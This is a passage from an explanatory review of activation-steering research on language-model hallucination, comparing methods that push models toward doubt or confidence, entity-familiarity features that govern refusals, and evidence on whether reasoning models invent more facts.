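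To decide how hard to push, Ji and colleagues use the gap between the two kinds of uncertainty, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty, or 0 if this is negative

If the answers vary a lot (0.8) and sound confident (0.1), α is 0.7. If the wording already expresses enough doubt, the model gets no push. (The method also caps α, at 3 for Qwen and 4 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. A gap between two numbers from 0 to 1 could never reach those caps, so the researchers presumably scale it up first.)

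### What replaced the false answers

The main result was a drop of about 30% in confident hallucinations. The table gives averages over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, as percentages of all questions. It covers the three models above and the larger Llama, none of which is a reasoning model.

| Model | Confident false answers | All false answers | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
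| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

No model got more questions right. In the smaller Llama, confident false answers fell by 10.1 points. Of that drop, 6.7 points came from the model declining to answer and 3.4 from it hedging answers that were still false. The split was similar in Mistral, but in Qwen, hedging accounted for 8.5 points of the 13.5-point drop.

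The extra refusals were better targeted at false answers than those produced by uniform steering. The smaller Llama lost 21% of its false answers and 4% of its right ones, compared with 25% and 4% for Mistral, 10% and 2% for Qwen, and 9% and 2% for the larger Llama. Under the earlier scoring rule, the refusals raise the smaller Llama's score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.3 points. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B by the same amount on every question, going from the confident extreme to the doubtful one raised the score only if the penalty was more than about 1 point.

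This selectivity must come mostly from the measure of semantic uncertainty, which determines where steering is applied. Two further tests on the smaller Llama support this. In one, the researchers replaced the direction with random vectors of the same size. In the other, they kept the direction but estimated both kinds of uncertainty with probes on the activations at the end of the question, instead of sampling ten answers. The table shows the rate of confident false answers.

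| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Sampled uncertainty, random vector | 20.1% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| Sampled uncertainty, doubt direction | 19.0% | 26.2% | 21.6% |
| Probe-estimated uncertainty, doubt direction | 22.3% | 28.5% | 29.7% |

Random vectors achieved about three-quarters of the doubt direction's reduction in hallucination on TriviaQA, and between a third and two-fifths on the other two datasets. On TriviaQA and PopQA, using sampled answers to decide when to steer with a random vector worked better than using probes to decide when to steer with the doubt direction. The choice of when to steer therefore matters about as much as the choice of direction.

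Surprisingly, random vectors helped even though they hardly changed how doubtful the wrong answers sounded. A change in the counting method may partly explain this. Before steering, the researchers counted every wrong answer as confident because hedged ones were rare. After steering, they counted a wrong answer as confident only if its verbal uncertainty was below a threshold.

Semantic uncertainty can also be a poor guide to errors. When asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, the model correctly named Auroras Encore in every sampled answer that the paper prints. But the answers differed on the jockey and the winning time, so the entropy was 1.83, and the steered model declined to answer, citing a lack of "real-time data access". Entropy can also be low when the model repeats the same error. When asked for a third divided by a half, the model treated "a third" as 3 and repeatedly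 answered 6. The entropy was zero, so this method would never steer the model towards doubt.

As with the adaptive steering of stated confidence, there is no comparison with an obvious alternative, in which the software uses the entropy itself to decline the question or attach a warning.

### Steering towards confidence instead

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, push the other way. Their method, USteer, raises the model's confidence in each token as it writes. A few layers before the end, USteer takes the activation z (after the model's usual rescaling) and compares it with w, the vector that the model uses to score the token that is ahead at that point:

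g(z) = (w · z)² / ‖z‖²

This is high when z points in nearly the same direction as w. USteer then calculates the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activation x raises g fastest, and takes one step of fixed size:

x ← x + α ∇g / ‖∇g‖

Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that w = (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4). Then g = 9/25 = 0.36. The gradient points along (0.8, −0.6), so a step with α = 1 turns the activation towards w, to (3.8, 3.4), and raises g to about 0.56. The gradient's direction is different for every token, so USteer has no fixed vector for confidence, and it needs no labelled examples.

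The step favours the token that already ranks highest at that layer, whether or not it leads to a right answer. The table shows accuracy without and with USteer on two sets of common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA) and two sets of maths problems.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50.9% → 54.1% | 58.5% → 63.3% | 34.2% → 36.2% | 37.8% → 39.4% |
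| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.7% → 79.2% | 68.6% → 70.7% | 79.9% → 81.0% | 54.7% → 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 84.4% → 85.3% | 72.5% → 75.6% | 91.5% → 91.7% | 75.2% → 77.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.5% → 86.9% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 94.5% → 95.0% | 77.2% → 77.2% |

Accuracy rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons, but most of the gains are small. On GSM8K, the smallest model went from 34.19% to 36.24%, or 27 more right answers out of 1,319. Each figure has a 95% interval of ±2.58 points, so the intervals overlap, and Liu, Hou and colleagues say that their main results don't establish statistical significance. Qwen3-32B gained 5, 1, 6 and 0 right answers in its four comparisons. It can write long reasoning traces, but the paper doesn't report whether it did so here. The other three models aren't reasoning models, although they were prompted to write a few sentences of working.

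Comparing separate intervals can miss real differences when both versions answer the same questions, and repeated sampling gives better evidence. Across five low-temperature runs of CommonsenseQA, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 53.6%, with intervals of less than half a point. These intervals account for randomness in the model's sampled answers but not for the choice of questions.

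According to the paper, pushing towards confidence leads away from errors because right answers tend to score higher on g. This held for GSM8K in the smallest model, where g two layers from the end separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.65. On StrategyQA, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.52 in each of the last three layers, barely better than chance, yet the model gained most on that dataset. So something else may explain at least some of the improvement.

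USteer's gains were largest where the model was least confident. It raised accuracy by 14.4 points on the 5% of answers with the lowest token probabilities, compared with 2.6 points overall. But three other methods that don't use the model's confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 to 9.8 points on the same 5%. Most of those answers were presumably wrong to begin with, in which case almost any change would tend to help. Liu, Hou and colleagues acknowledge that USteer may reinforce errors the model is already confident about.

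### How opposite pushes can both succeed

USteer's evaluation counts every wrong answer as a hallucination and doesn't credit refusals. On multiple-choice questions and sums, its hallucination rate is 100% minus accuracy, so it can fall only if the model gets more questions right. By that measure, the intervention by Ji and colleagues would have slightly increased hallucination in the smaller Llama, whose accuracy fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

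The tasks differ as well. A model that alternates between two answers to a maths problem may be able to solve it, and steering it towards the leading answer can stop it from switching away. A model that gives ten different composers for the same opera probably can't identify the right one, and making it more confident would only make it give one of them consistently. The results therefore don't conflict, but neither supports a general rule that increasing or decreasing doubt reduces hallucination.

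USteer could also make the remaining errors harder to detect. At a temperature of 1, it lowered the average number of distinct answers across five runs from 2.37 to 2.20 and raised the average token probability from 0.675 to 0.719, but about half the answers were still wrong. Semantic uncertainty measures how much answers differ between samples, so it is less likely to flag mistakes that the model repeats consistently.

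### When a familiar name turns off "I don't know"

Some factual hallucinations may begin when a model treats a name as one it knows, before it starts to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which is a reasoning model. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

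They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to one group and not the other. For each feature they calculated

separation = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

and kept the feature whose lowest separation across the four kinds of name was highest. They found an unknown-name feature by reversing the subtraction. In the smaller Gemma, the known-name feature responds to "12 Angry Men" and the unknown-name feature to "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers.

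These features came from the base model, but they also affect the chat-tuned version. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made the smaller Gemma decline nearly every time, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model declined a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when the known-name feature was added. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama. The added vectors were also very large, with about twice the norm of the activation itself, although adding random features at the same strength provides a partial control.

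Steering the unknown-name feature seems to affect the model's recall as well as its willingness to answer. Later attention heads normally collect facts from the last token of a name, and adding the feature made them attend to that token less, even when the name was famous. A model steered this way may decline partly because it can no longer retrieve the fact. However, the steering doesn't help the model choose which questions to decline.

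A 2025 Anthropic circuit study on the Transformer Circuits Thread described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which isn't a reasoning model. Features that mark the assistant's turn directly activate features for "can't answer the question", so the model declines by default. Familiar names and questions with known answers activate other features that suppress this default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, hallucination can occur when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, because the name alone can switch off the default. This is almost the reverse of the account that Mazzaccara and colleagues give of Qwen3-4B, where certainty is the default and doubt has to override it. Both accounts could be right, since Mazzaccara and colleagues studied logic puzzles in a different model.

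If familiarity controls refusal, refusal will fail when the name is familiar. A direction built from known and unknown names would then prevent answers about invented people but do little to prevent false details about real ones. *Do I Know This Entity?* identifies a different feature that could help, which is active on text about undisclosed or unconfirmed information. Among questions that the chat model had answered, this feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. Ferrando and colleagues used it only to predict errors.

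Later work also distinguishes familiarity from reliability. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026) tests whether a familiarity signal in the activations of four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, indicates whether their answers about athletes, cities, writers and musicians are true. The forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will abstain. An August 2025 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a case in which playing a small child activated an "I don't know" feature in a model that knew the answer, so such a feature can reflect the role a model is playing as well as what it knows.

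### Do reasoning models invent more facts?

Reasoning models make more false claims than non-reasoning models on most factual tests. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Both reasoning models made more false claims on all six, and their factual precision, the share of claims that are supported, was more than ten points lower on average. QwQ-32B's precision was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its counterpart, but its answers were also more detailed. DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 and also gave less detail, so greater detail doesn't explain its additional errors.

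*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found the same tendency on three hallucination benchmarks in twelve models trained either with reinforcement learning or on long traces. Most errors came from mistakes in the reasoning. The next most common error was a final answer that contradicted correct reasoning, and more doubt in the trace would do little to prevent that.

Results on short factual questions are less consistent. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) notes that DeepSeek reported better results for R1 on SimpleQA, while OpenAI reported worse hallucination for o3. The paper attributes part of the difference to training. It found problems in models trained only to imitate another model's traces, and in models that started reinforcement learning without being fine-tuned first. It also links the increase in hallucination to uncertainty that doesn't match accuracy.

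Fewer refusals could explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right, gets 45 wrong and declines 30. After reasoning training, it gets 30 right, gets 65 wrong and declines 5. One developer could report progress because the model gives 5 more correct answers, while another could report a setback because it makes 20 more false statements. This is the same effect as the hallucination tax, but on answerable questions.

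*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that don't exist, suggests that the amount of reasoning isn't the main cause of hallucination. Reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones overall. They were more likely to abstain when asked whether something existed but did much worse on other prompts, which suggests that they often don't apply a doubt they can express when asked directly. Yet gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. Writing a trace may help the model recall facts. It's also possible that fewer hallucinations were counted because many of its traces at medium and high effort ran past the token limit, leaving responses with no final answer.

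Unfinished traces could distort a steering test in the same way, because steering towards doubt makes reasoning models write longer traces and sometimes never finish. This could lower the measured hallucination rate without the model declining, hedging or answering correctly. In the closest existing test, Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode on and made it decline more questions about invented names, but they didn't check whether the answers it still gave were true. Most remedies proposed for reasoning models change how they are trained, as in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026). The method of Ji and colleagues would also need much more computation in these models, because measuring semantic uncertainty would mean generating ten full traces for every question.
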